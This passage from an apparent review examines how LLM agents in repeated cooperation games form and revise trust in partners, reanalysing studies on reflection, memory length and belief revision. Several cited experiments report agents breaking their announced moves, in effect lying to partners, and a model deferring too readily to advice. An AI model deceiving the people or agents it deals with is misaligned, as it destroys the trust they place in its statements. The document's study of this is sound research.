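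The problem persisted in more capable models with more freedom to edit their notes. Zhang and colleagues let several models freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, 80 at its best with memory and 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, which was still above its score without memory. But the declines may have several causes, including lessons that mixed up different kinds of puzzle, so they don't show how much harm came from rereading old conclusions.

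### An agent that avoids a partner stops learning about it

In Du's example of a self-reinforcing error, an agent wrongly concludes that a piece of software always returns an error with a certain setting. The belief persists without any misreading because the agent never uses the setting again, so it never finds out that the setting works.

Psychologists call this pattern in people the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that after sitting on a hot stove lid, a cat won't sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, explains that people go back to restaurants they like and avoid those where they had a bad meal. They therefore tend to correct an opinion that is too high, but not one that is too low.

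Suppose good partners always mean to cooperate but defect by accident 10 per cent of the time. An agent that shuns anyone who defects in the first three rounds will lose 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, of its good partners. Because it stops interacting with them, it will never learn that their defections were accidents.

Suppose bad partners defect 60 per cent of the time. About 6.4 per cent of them will cooperate three times in a row and keep the agent's trust. The agent continues to play with these partners, and if it keeps shunning any that defect, it will still trust only 0.4 per cent of the bad partners after six rounds. By then it will also have shunned 47 per cent of the good partners.

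A more tolerant agent could wait for a second defection. It would lose only 2.8 per cent of good partners in the first three rounds, but it would still trust 35 per cent of bad ones after those rounds. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a betrayal does and how easily the agent can find another partner. If there are plenty of other millers, the baker may be right to drop Mara, even though he probably drops some good suppliers this way.

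A numerical trust score can get stuck in the same way. Mara ended her bad week at 0.32 under the simple updating rule with *a* at 0.3. If the baker buys only from suppliers above 0.4, she will make no deliveries to him, and her score will stay at 0.32 because the rule has no new outcomes to work with.

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applied this reasoning to impressions of other people. Bad impressions make people less likely to meet again, so they last longer than good ones. Bad impressions are more likely to change between people who see each other often anyway, such as neighbours or colleagues. This could partly explain why people view other groups more negatively, since they meet members of those groups less often.

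*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that meeting a partner less often after a bad start is enough to bias an agent's belief, even if the agent doesn't avoid the partner completely. In one example, a learner tries an option whose true average value is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. After two tries, the learner takes ten more if the average so far is positive, but only one more if it is negative. The final estimate is the average of everything the learner has seen.

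If a learner's first two tries average +1, it makes ten more, which bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, it makes only one more, which brings the expected final average up to −2/3. A bad start therefore affects the final estimate more than a good one does. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative one.

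Denrell proves the same kind of bias for a rule that, like the simple trust score, gives more weight to recent outcomes. Learners who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires avoid only part of this bias. Their beliefs are correct on average, but in the standard case, where values follow a bell curve, most of them still end up with an opinion that is too low, balanced by a minority whose opinion is well above the average. The bias fades as learners collect more outcomes, so a baker who still buys a little from Mara should eventually correct his opinion of her.

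Bai et al. also ran a simulation with four equally helpful groups, which shows how a learner can underestimate a group that has done nothing wrong. The learner initially estimated every group's helpfulness at 50 per cent. One helpful meeting raised its estimate for that group to 67 per cent and a second raised it to 75 per cent, while its estimates for the groups it had not met stayed at 50. The learner therefore kept returning to the group it had tried first by chance, and never learned that the others were just as helpful.

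In another version, the learner began with a strong favourable belief about one group, as if it had already had about nine helpful meetings with that group, and settled on it even faster. Participants who had heard beforehand that one group was generous later reported larger differences between the four equal groups than those who had heard nothing. A favourable note about one supplier could similarly harm the others, even if the agent has no negative beliefs about them.

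Experiments with people suggest that missing feedback can keep a mistaken belief in place. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in an economic game. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. They became less cynical if they learned how every stranger had behaved, but not if they learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

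False first impressions don't always last. In *The road not taken* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between two identical options after misleading early results had made one look better. The researchers found no lasting bias when a good choice earned money, but when it meant avoiding something unpleasant, the bias remained in both participants' choices and their beliefs about the options. It's unclear whether language models would show the same difference.

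Even without reflection, an agent that reads only a raw record can stop dealing with a partner after two bad entries, and it will then get no new entries about that partner. A written judgement may make this more likely, but an experiment that lets agents choose their partners freely could find persistent distrust both in agents that reflect and in those that don't.

The effect also depends on what the agent sees when it withholds trust. In the trust game, a player who sends nothing doesn't find out how much the other player would have returned. In Avalon, leaders could leave Eve off every mission and still learn about her, because she took part in the discussions and the program revealed her role after each game.

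In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent sees its partner's move even in rounds when the agent defects, so it can find out that the partner has started to cooperate. But the agent's defections can change what the partner does. Suppose the partner cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. If the agent defects every round out of suspicion, the partner will cooperate once and then defect in every later round. The agent's record of these moves is accurate and seems to confirm its suspicion, unless it notices that each of the partner's defections followed one of its own.

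## Do agents that reflect resist contrary evidence?

An agent that keeps distrusting a partner may be weighing the evidence correctly. By the earlier figures, the baker should still think Mara more likely unreliable than not after five straight punctual deliveries. Someone who saw him turn her away at that point couldn't tell whether he was being stubborn or careful. Psychologists studying stubborn beliefs in people avoided this problem by withdrawing all the evidence for a belief instead of presenting evidence against it.

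### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and then told them that they had done well or badly. In a debriefing, the experimenters explained that they had decided these results in advance and that the feedback had no connection with anyone's ability. Participants who had been told they did well still rated themselves higher than those who had been told they did badly, and expected to do better in future.

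In the second experiment, observers watched both the feedback and the debriefing, and they too kept their first impressions of the participant. These impressions are the human counterpart of partner beliefs. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how impressions can persist after their basis is discredited, generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested whether writing an explanation makes such a belief harder to remove. Sixty students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half read cases suggesting that good firefighters take more risks than bad ones, and half read cases suggesting the opposite. A third of the students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. The experimenters told these students and half of the others that both cases were invented. Everyone then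 estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. The table gives the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over ten students.

| | Cases suggested risk helps | Cases suggested risk hurts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 42 | −39 | 81 |
| Debriefing after writing an explanation | 37 | −31 | 68 |
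| Debriefing, no explanation | 26 | −10 | 36 |

The debriefing removed more than half of the gap among students who had written nothing, but only about a sixth among those who had written an explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation continues to imply the conclusion even without the cases that prompted it. A reflection could work the same way, since "Mara is unreliable" makes sense without any deliveries to support it.

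Anderson and colleagues add that keeping a belief after a debriefing is sometimes rational. Thinking about why taking risks might help a firefighter can remind someone of good reasons that don't depend on the invented cases. But the two groups of students ended up with opposite beliefs about the same question, so they can't both have been right.

The baker's equivalent of a debriefing would be discovering that his program had recorded another miller's missed deliveries under Mara's name. His estimate should then return to 50 per cent at once. Punctual deliveries from Mara are evidence against his belief and should change it gradually. But if the entries about the missed deliveries disappear from his memory, he has learned nothing new about Mara and has no reason to trust her more.

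### Twenty rounds against a constant defector

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed entries in this way. Their agents played 20 rounds against a program that always defects. After 14 rounds, the experimenters altered the game history the agents received. They expected that the agents might start to cooperate once the record of defections was gone. Some agents also wrote reflections on the game and received them again in later rounds.

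The experiment used four models that are small or fairly old by now: GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Half of the 48 runs used reflection, and each run included four versions of the game, one for each treatment of the history. The table gives the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, from the first 14 rounds to the last six. The last two columns subtract the change in the control, where the experimenters left the history unchanged.

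| Treatment of the history | With reflection | Without reflection | With reflection, net of control | Without reflection, net of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −7.84 | −2.88 | | |
| Opponent's defections removed | −9.33 | −0.79 | −1.49 | +2.09 |
| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −5.56 | −3.17 | +2.28 | −0.29 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −10.32 | −3.77 | −2.48 | −0.89 |
| Average | −8.26 | −2.65 | | |

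Monoli and colleagues conclude from the averages that reflection acts as a "cognitive anchor". They changed the history but not the reflections, so the agent's reasons for defecting were still in the prompt. On this interpretation, the agent gave more weight to those reasons than to the new history.

But nothing in the new history contradicted the agents' beliefs. The opponent never cooperated, so a history cut to three or seven rounds contained only defections, and a history with the defections removed contained none of the opponent's moves. Nobody told the agents that the missing records were false, as a debriefing would have. An agent that finds an empty log and its own note that the opponent always defects should believe the note, which in this case was true. When the log is intact, a note can lead the model to count the same defections twice, but here the note may be the only evidence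 left. When Liu and colleagues filled the history with invented cooperation instead of removing entries, cooperation did rise.

Distrust also raised the agents' scores. Against this opponent, an agent earns 1 point for defecting and nothing for cooperating, so the agents whose cooperation fell the most improved their scores the most.

The paper also reports a "forgiveness" rate of 8 per cent before the history changed and 7 per cent afterwards. Its counts for the earlier rounds include 650 moves that followed cooperation, which must have been the agent's own because the opponent never cooperated. The rate therefore measures how often an agent cooperated just after defecting, which would have been a mistake against an opponent that always defected.

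### What the control shows

Most of the difference between agents with and without reflection appeared even in the control, where the history was left unchanged. Cooperation there fell by 7.84 points with reflection and 2.88 without, a gap of 4.96 points, compared with 5.61 across all treatments. Whatever made the reflecting agents less cooperative late in the game therefore had an effect even when their memory had not been altered.

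The best test of the anchor theory compares the changes in cooperation after subtracting the change in the control. Removing the defections lowered cooperation by 1.49 points in reflecting agents and raised it by 2.09 in the others, which fits the theory. But keeping only the last three rounds raised cooperation by 2.28 points in reflecting agents and lowered it by 0.29 in the others, which goes against it.

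Both results could easily be due to chance. Each treatment, with or without reflection, had 24 runs, giving 336 moves before the change and 144 after it. If the moves were independent, a cooperation rate of about 20 per cent over 144 moves would have a standard error of 3.3 points. Including the uncertainty in the earlier rate raises the standard error of the change in rate to about 4.1 points. Subtracting the control raises it to 5.8, and comparing reflecting agents with the others raises it to about 8. The difference that fits the theory is 3.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 12. This estimate is rough because moves in the same run tend to be alike.

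Differences of more than 5 points can also arise by chance in this experiment. In half of the runs, agents never received any game history, so removing defections from it could have no effect. Cooperation in these runs still fell by 5.95 points under that treatment and by only 0.69 points in the control.

Separating these runs from the others weakens the anchor theory further. Agents with neither a history nor reflections cooperated exactly half the time both before and after round 14, probably because two of the models always cooperated and the other two never did. Combining this with the paper's averages gives the change for all four kinds of agent:

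| | With reflection | Without reflection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a game history | −9.9 | −5.3 | 4.6 |
| Agents without a game history | −6.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The gap was at least as large among agents that had no history to alter, so reflections overriding an altered history can't have caused it.

Removing the defections may even have helped in the runs where agents had a history. Cooperation in those runs fell by 4.17 points after the removal, compared with 10.02 in the control. If cooperation did not change under any treatment for agents with neither history nor reflections, the same arithmetic gives a fall of 6.8 points for reflecting agents with a history after the removal, and 14.3 in the control. The −1.49 that seems to support the theory would then come entirely from runs with nothing to remove. But each of these figures is based on only 12 runs, so they are no better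 as evidence that removal works.

For agents with a history, even the overall fall in cooperation has a simpler explanation. All of them cooperated in the first round, before they knew anything about the opponent, and most stopped as soon as they saw it defect. Excluding the first round, their cooperation rate fell from about 10.4 to 9.2 per cent, rather than from 16.8.

Reflection may still have had some effect, since reflecting agents lost more cooperation under every treatment and with every model. The overall gap of 5.61 points is about twice its standard error, on the same rough assumptions. Among agents without a history, those that reflected cooperated about 19 per cent of the time in the first 14 rounds, compared with 50 per cent for those that didn't, a much larger difference. The reflections may have carried information about the opponent that the missing history would otherwise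 have supplied, or being asked to reflect may have made the models more cautious.

Either way, the agents were moving towards the correct response to this opponent. If the program had started cooperating in round 15 and the agents had not responded, that would have been evidence of a grudge.

### Trust scores that agents rewrite every round

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), partners did change their behaviour. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately planned a move, announced a move to the others and then made a move, which could differ from the announcement. The program then showed each agent what everyone had announced, done and earned, along with the agent's current opinion of each partner. It prompted the agent to update each opinion with a sentence or two and a trust score from 1 to 5.

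The next planning prompt contained these new opinions but not the record of earlier rounds. An agent therefore had one current opinion of each partner, whereas a Smallville agent accumulates reflections.

The clearest change came when five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a public goods game. Each agent had 5 tokens per round, and the program multiplied the common pot by 1.5 before sharing it out. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with the trust score recorded at the end of the round.

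| Round | Announcements broken | Trust score | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.98 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.58 | 5.17 |
| 4 | 16% | 3.25 | 5.47 |
| 6 | 7% | 3.73 | 5.76 |
| 10 | 8% | 4.19 | 6.07 |

In the first round, every agent went against its announcement and gave its partners the lowest possible score. Honesty improved sharply in the second round, but the average score rose only to about 2, which the scale defines as "probably untrustworthy". Some caution was reasonable after everyone had lied. The scores then kept rising as the agents continued to be mostly honest.

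Cooperation also improved. A payoff of 5 means nobody contributed, and the last-round average of 6.07 corresponds to contributions of about 2.1 tokens each.

The agents also played the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Claude broke 100 per cent of its announcements in the first round, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent in later rounds. Its average trust score rose from 1.00 to 2.92 as its partners became more honest. Copies of GPT-5.2 kept lying, breaking 97 per cent of their announcements, and their trust in one another stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2.

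### What the scores measured

Shi and colleagues caution that the scores moved in the right direction but were not always well calibrated. If they were, the same score would always correspond to about the same rate of kept promises. In round 5 of the public goods game, copies of Claude broke 6 per cent of their announcements and gave one another an average score of 3.50. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke 11 per cent, which is not much more, but their average score was 2.08.

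This difference may mean that GPT-5.2 was slow to forgive, but it could also come from the wording of the scale. A score of 1 means the partner "will definitely defect/lie", which combines two kinds of bad behaviour. By round 5, the GPT-5.2 agents were contributing only about 0.2 tokens each and mostly announcing this truthfully. Agents could therefore give the same partner a low score for contributing so little or a high score for being honest about it.

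In the diner's dilemma, trust scores usually followed honesty rather than cooperation. Copies of Llama 4 Maverick nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. As a result, they all came close to the best shared outcome, but their average trust in one another was only 1.07.

The opposite happened in groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2. All the agents ordered the expensive dish throughout, so their payoffs stayed at 2.00. At first they announced the cheap dish, but by the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive one. Shi and colleagues report that trust rose from about 1.3 to about 4, although their averages for early and late rounds show rises of at most 1.3 points. They conclude that trust scores reflect how reliable a partner's signals are, not how well the group does. By this measure, a miller who truthfully announced every week that she would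 not deliver could earn the baker's trust.

The scores are also the models' own reports, which may not match the beliefs that guide their choices. Kumaran (2026) studied a related kind of self-report in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* and found that models' reported confidence reflects their commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

These results show that a written belief about a partner can change quickly when the program has the agent write a new one each round. They don't show what reflection contributed, because every agent reflected. The partners' behaviour also wasn't scripted, so an agent's trust and its partner's honesty may have influenced each other. Claude's distrust was based on a single bad round, so the results don't show how it would treat a partner that had cheated 20 times before reforming.

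### One betrayal and an apology

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) scripted both a betrayal and a return to cooperation. Their agents, running on Gemini Pro, played firms that choose how much to produce, knowing that more output lowers the price for everyone. Two identical firms, each acting only in its own interest, would each produce 5 units and earn 25. If both limit themselves to 3.75 units, they earn about 28 each, but a firm whose rival produces 3.75 can earn even more by producing 5.625.

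Two agents had settled on 3.75 units each by the fifth round. In round 6, the experimenters made one agent's opponent produce 5.625 units, the amount that made betrayal most profitable. The agent responded with 5 units. Its most profitable response would have been about 4.7, so it gave up a little profit to punish the opponent. In round 7, the experimenters cut the opponent's output to 2.5 units as an apology, and the agent immediately returned to 3.75.

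Yao and colleagues estimate how much weight the agent gives to the opponent's profit. The weight dropped from 1 to 0 after the betrayal and returned to 1 after the apology. This is direct evidence of forgiveness, because the estimate comes from the agent's actions rather than a score it reported.

The test was easy, though. The opponent had a record of cooperation, defected once and then made a generous gesture that cost it money. The agents had no separate reflection step, so no stored judgment that the opponent was untrustworthy could have kept them from forgiving it. Yao and colleagues also give an example prompt from another of their games, with instructions to match an opponent's cooperation and punish exploitation. If agents in the production game had similar instructions, those may partly explain why they forgave the opponent.

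### Facts that no longer hold

Studies of models that aren't interacting with other agents can help show how well models revise beliefs in general. *AGM-Bench* tests this with 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information may contradict what the model has already accepted. Its standard is the AGM (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson) theory of belief revision. As *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) explains, this theory treats beliefs as sentences that an agent either accepts or doesn't. Under the theory, when new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent should give up the ones that explain and inform the least.

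The seven models in *AGM-Bench* usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they often changed more of their beliefs than necessary. After several revisions in a row, they kept relying on information that had been withdrawn, which the paper calls severe "belief inertia", and also dropped beliefs that the new information did not affect. For example, a model told that a bridge is closed, and then that this was a mistake, might keep planning for a closed bridge and forget which side of the river the mill is on.

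Two models trained for reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions. Both models are old, so newer ones may do better.

This kind of inertia is more like the failed debriefings than a grudge, because the problems withdraw a fact and the right answer is then clear. When Mara delivers on time, no earlier fact is withdrawn, and the delivery doesn't contradict "Mara is unreliable". It only makes the statement less likely, and AGM theory can't represent that because it has no degrees of belief.

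### Advice against a model's own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London measured degrees of belief. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The model then received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and it answered again.

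Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small model. When the researchers hid the model's answer from it and gave it advice that contradicted that answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under probability theory. If a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. With a fall 2.58 times as large, its confidence would drop to about 37 per cent and it would switch. Advice that agreed with the model moved its confidence only about 10 per cent more than it should have.

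The same model became much more stubborn when it could see its earlier answer:

| | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city but raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points. The model still gave the advice too much weight, and after allowing for this boost, its confidence fell about twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

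The effect depended on whether the visible answer was presented as the model's own. When the researchers presented it as another model's, the model changed it 33.2 per cent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden. A reflection is a conclusion that the agent's own model wrote earlier, so if the prompt presents "Mara is unreliable" as the baker's own conclusion, he may hold on to it more firmly than if the same sentence came from the postman. But Smallville lists reflections among other statements without the clear sign of authorship that Kumaran and colleagues used, so the effect might be weaker there.

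Models also don't stick to every answer that appears to be their own. In another test, the researchers asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers. It could check this answer for itself, as the baker could check his opinion of Mara if the prompt also contained her deliveries.

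### Stubborn and easily swayed

These findings seem to conflict on whether models change their minds too little or too much, but a model can do both if it reacts about equally strongly to weak and strong evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found this pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. They asked it to estimate an opponent's cards in two-player poker and compared its 1,084 estimates with the correct probabilities. Its changes were three to six times too large, and their size was almost unrelated to how informative the opponent's actions were.

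In the baker example, such a model could err in both directions. One punctual delivery should divide the odds that Mara is unreliable by 1.8, and learning that the two missed deliveries were someone else's should divide them by 25. A model that divided the odds by 5 each time would lower them too much after the delivery and too little after the correction, leaving them at five to one that Mara is unreliable.

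Confidence can have a similar effect, because Gemma's likelihood of switching answers tended to change abruptly with its confidence. When its earlier answer was hidden and an adviser with 60 per cent accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below 92 per cent, and mostly kept its answer above that. Two agents with slightly different opinions of Mara could therefore respond quite differently to the same praise of her.

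The type of evidence matters too. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training models to please people may make them defer when an adviser says outright that their answer is wrong. A partner that starts to cooperate doesn't tell the agent that its belief is wrong, so the agent has to notice the change and draw that conclusion itself. The baker might therefore be swayed too easily when the postman vouches for Mara and give too little weight to her punctual deliveries.

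Some of the remaining differences may come from how the program handles the old belief. Shi and colleagues' agents received new evidence and an instruction to update their opinions, and each new opinion replaced the old one. In Smallville, agents get no such instruction, and "Mara is unreliable" stays in memory, where a later search may return it without any record of her recent deliveries. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep distrusting a partner who had become reliable under those conditions.

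## Does the belief steer cooperation more than the events behind it?

If the baker still refuses Mara's flour after a month of punctual deliveries, the cause may be the stored sentence "Mara is unreliable", or it may be the two missed deliveries, which his program could still be retrieving. It is very hard to tell which in normal use, because the model writes an agent's beliefs from its record of events, so the two usually agree.

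Many experiments show the agent either its beliefs or the events behind them, but not both. Shi and colleagues' agents planned their moves from current opinions and trust scores, without the record of earlier rounds. Other agents read a record and store no opinions. Ellawela's Avalon players had both when they chose teams, but their notes mostly agreed with the past games. Monoli and colleagues altered the record but not the reflections, and the altered record didn't contradict the reflections.

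A belief can also influence a choice without entering memory. A model that reads a list of moves may decide, as it writes out its reasoning, that its partner is hostile, and then defect. If the program doesn't save that reasoning, the model has to reach the conclusion again in the next round. Evidence that these unsaved beliefs affect choices is only indirect evidence about reflection.

### Cooperation can collapse without stored beliefs

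In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, two or three copies of a model play one another for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gives a 99 per cent probability that another round will follow, and lists everyone's moves and payoffs for a set number of past rounds, from 0 to 80. The agents write some reasoning before each move, but later prompts don't include it, and there is no reflection step.

The researchers ran seven models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a version of the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number in points, but the player who named it gains 2 more and the other loses 2. Both do well if they name 5, but each gains by going just below the other. In this version of the trust game, both players choose at the same time. They get 10 points each if both cooperate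 and 4 each if neither does.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated 3 to 85 percentage points less when they saw 80 past rounds than when they saw two. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent at every history length of two rounds or more. The table gives some examples, in per cent.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
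|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 51 | 33 | 7 |

The same model's cooperation could be unaffected in one game and collapse in another, so a long record doesn't harm cooperation by itself. All seven models are open-weight and well behind today's best, and stronger ones may respond differently.

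Most of these agents were playing a partner with an equally long memory that was also defecting, not one that had improved, so the collapse in cooperation isn't clear evidence of a grudge. A better test paired an agent that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two. In the trust game, the long-memory copy of Llama 4 Scout cooperated 4 per cent of the time, while its partner did so 32 per cent of the time. The gap was between 10 and 28 percentage points in all five models tested. However, the short-memory agent always played as player 1, and the payoffs when only one player cooperates depend on the role, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

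Liu and colleagues suggest that defections in the record lead to more defections. One defection provokes another in return, both stay visible for many rounds, and the prompt gradually fills with defections, including the agent's own. Gemma 3 12B tried cooperating to break such a cycle when two rounds were visible, but with 80 visible it wrote in round 256 that its opponent consistently defected and that it saw no reason to change strategy. The model produced this judgement about its partner from the list of moves, and no program stored it.

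### Changing the events

The strongest evidence that the events steer cooperation comes from the runs with invented rounds of cooperation, in which the researchers varied how many of the 80 visible rounds were genuine. The table shows the percentage of the time each model cooperated in the trust game. For comparison, the last row shows the results for agents that saw two genuine rounds and nothing else.

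| Visible history | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 genuine rounds | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 35 |
| 40 genuine, 40 invented | 11 | 13 | 32 | 12 | 29 |
| 20 genuine, 60 invented | 25 | 18 | 54 | 46 | 30 |
| 10 genuine, 70 invented | 46 | 26 | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| 2 genuine, 78 invented | 84 | 36 | 97 | 88 | 45 |
| 2 genuine, none invented | 51 | 29 | 51 | 45 | 38 |

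All five models cooperated more when they saw two genuine rounds and 78 invented ones than when they saw only the two genuine rounds, so the invented rounds did more than push old defections out of view.

A related test in the traveller's dilemma compared an invented history of pure cooperation with one that mixed cooperation and defection. With two genuine rounds in each case, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 per cent of the time after the cooperative history and 3 per cent after the mixed one. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time after either history.

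These figures probably overstate how much the record influences a single choice. The agents were playing copies of themselves, so when invented rounds made one agent more cooperative, its partner saw more genuine cooperation. An agent that reads about 78 cooperative rounds would also form a better opinion of its partner, so the experiment changed both the events and any passing interpretation of them. It still shows that what an agent reads about past events can change cooperation substantially without a stored belief.

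### Removing or changing the written reasoning

In another test, Liu and colleagues told the agents to output only a move, with no reasoning. In 15 of the 18 combinations where cooperation had declined, agents with 80 rounds of history cooperated more under this instruction. Cooperation rose by more than 20 points in five of the 15 and by less than 10 in seven. The table shows cooperation rates, in per cent, with 2 and 80 rounds of history visible.

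| Model and game | With written reasoning | Without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 51 → 7 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, traveller's dilemma | 89 → 8 | 97 → 85 |
| Gemma 3 12B, traveller's dilemma | 70 → 35 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92 → 21 | 97 → 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 93 → 7 | 91 → 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, public goods game | 74 → 53 | 0 → 0 |

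The researchers conclude that reasoning can amplify the collapse of cooperation, because agents that list past defections justify retaliation more easily. This would be evidence that how agents interpret events matters as well as the events themselves.

But the agents with and without reasoning were interpreting different events. When Llama 3.3 70B played without reasoning, both copies cooperated in every round, so their records contained no defections. Reasoning may have caused the first few defections without affecting how the agents interpreted them later. An experimenter could separate these effects by showing the same fixed record to agents that reason and agents that don't.

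Other results also fit the researchers' explanation poorly. In several games, the two GPT-OSS models declined about as steeply without written reasoning as with it. These models normally reason before they answer, so the instruction may have hidden their reasoning without stopping it. Without reasoning, Gemma contributed to the public pot only when it saw exactly three past rounds, and then it contributed 79 per cent of the time. Several models' results at that history length look much the same with and without reasoning, so those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

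The researchers counted how often agents running on five models used suspicious words, such as "betray", "risk" and "defection", and cooperative ones, such as "trust", "mutual" and "long-term". As the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80, the frequency of suspicious words changed little, by between −11 and +7 per cent. Cooperative words became rarer in every model, by 7 per cent in Llama 4 Scout and 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

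So as their records lengthened, the agents wrote less about what they could gain by cooperating, but they didn't make more accusations. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they grew more convinced their partner was a traitor, though a model could express such a belief in neutral words. The counts also ignore context, so "mutual defection" counts toward both lists. And agents that have stopped cooperating have less cooperation to write about, whatever made them stop.

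Training gives more direct evidence that the way a model reasons affects its choices. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for their focus on future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game. It also rose from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma, neither of which was in the training data.

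They selected the examples for their reasoning rather than the move that followed, but 98 per cent of those that passed their filter ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate whatever the record contains. Playing it against a partner that keeps defecting would help show whether it had learned to weigh past events differently.

### The tone of agents' explanations

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, also looked for signs of interpretation in what agents write. They placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat surface, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with every agent within a certain distance. Payoffs were larger between close neighbours. At each of 500 steps, each agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. It could see its neighbours'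 current strategies and up to three past encounters with each.

In the main experiment, the prompt gave each agent random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers also ran a version without these scores. A small language model rated the tone of sentences in which agents mentioned the past, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Past encounters visible | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them | Tone, all steps | Tone, first 30 steps |
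|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% | +0.60 | +0.49 |
| 1 | 26% | 83% | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 14% | 75% | −0.02 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 8% | 51% | −0.24 | −0.09 |

With more memory, the agents cooperated less and wrote about the past more negatively. Hishiki and colleagues conclude that the model interprets its memory more negatively as the memory grows, and that this interpretation suppresses cooperation. They point out that the more negative tone appears in the first 30 steps, before the population has settled into widespread defection.

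A simpler explanation is that agents with more memory had more bad events to write about. Half of the agents started as defectors, so an agent that could see three past encounters would soon have had defections to mention, while an agent with no memory had none. A negative sentence may just accurately describe what happened. The agents also gave their reasons after choosing a strategy, so the sentences may justify a choice without having influenced it.

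The personality comparison is better evidence that events alone don't determine cooperation. Under the same rules and with one past encounter visible, agents with personality scores cooperated 26 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for agents without them. The researchers suggest that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism defected early and spread distrust. If so, the personality text also changed the events, because the other agents then had more defections in their records.

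### When reflection keeps cooperation going

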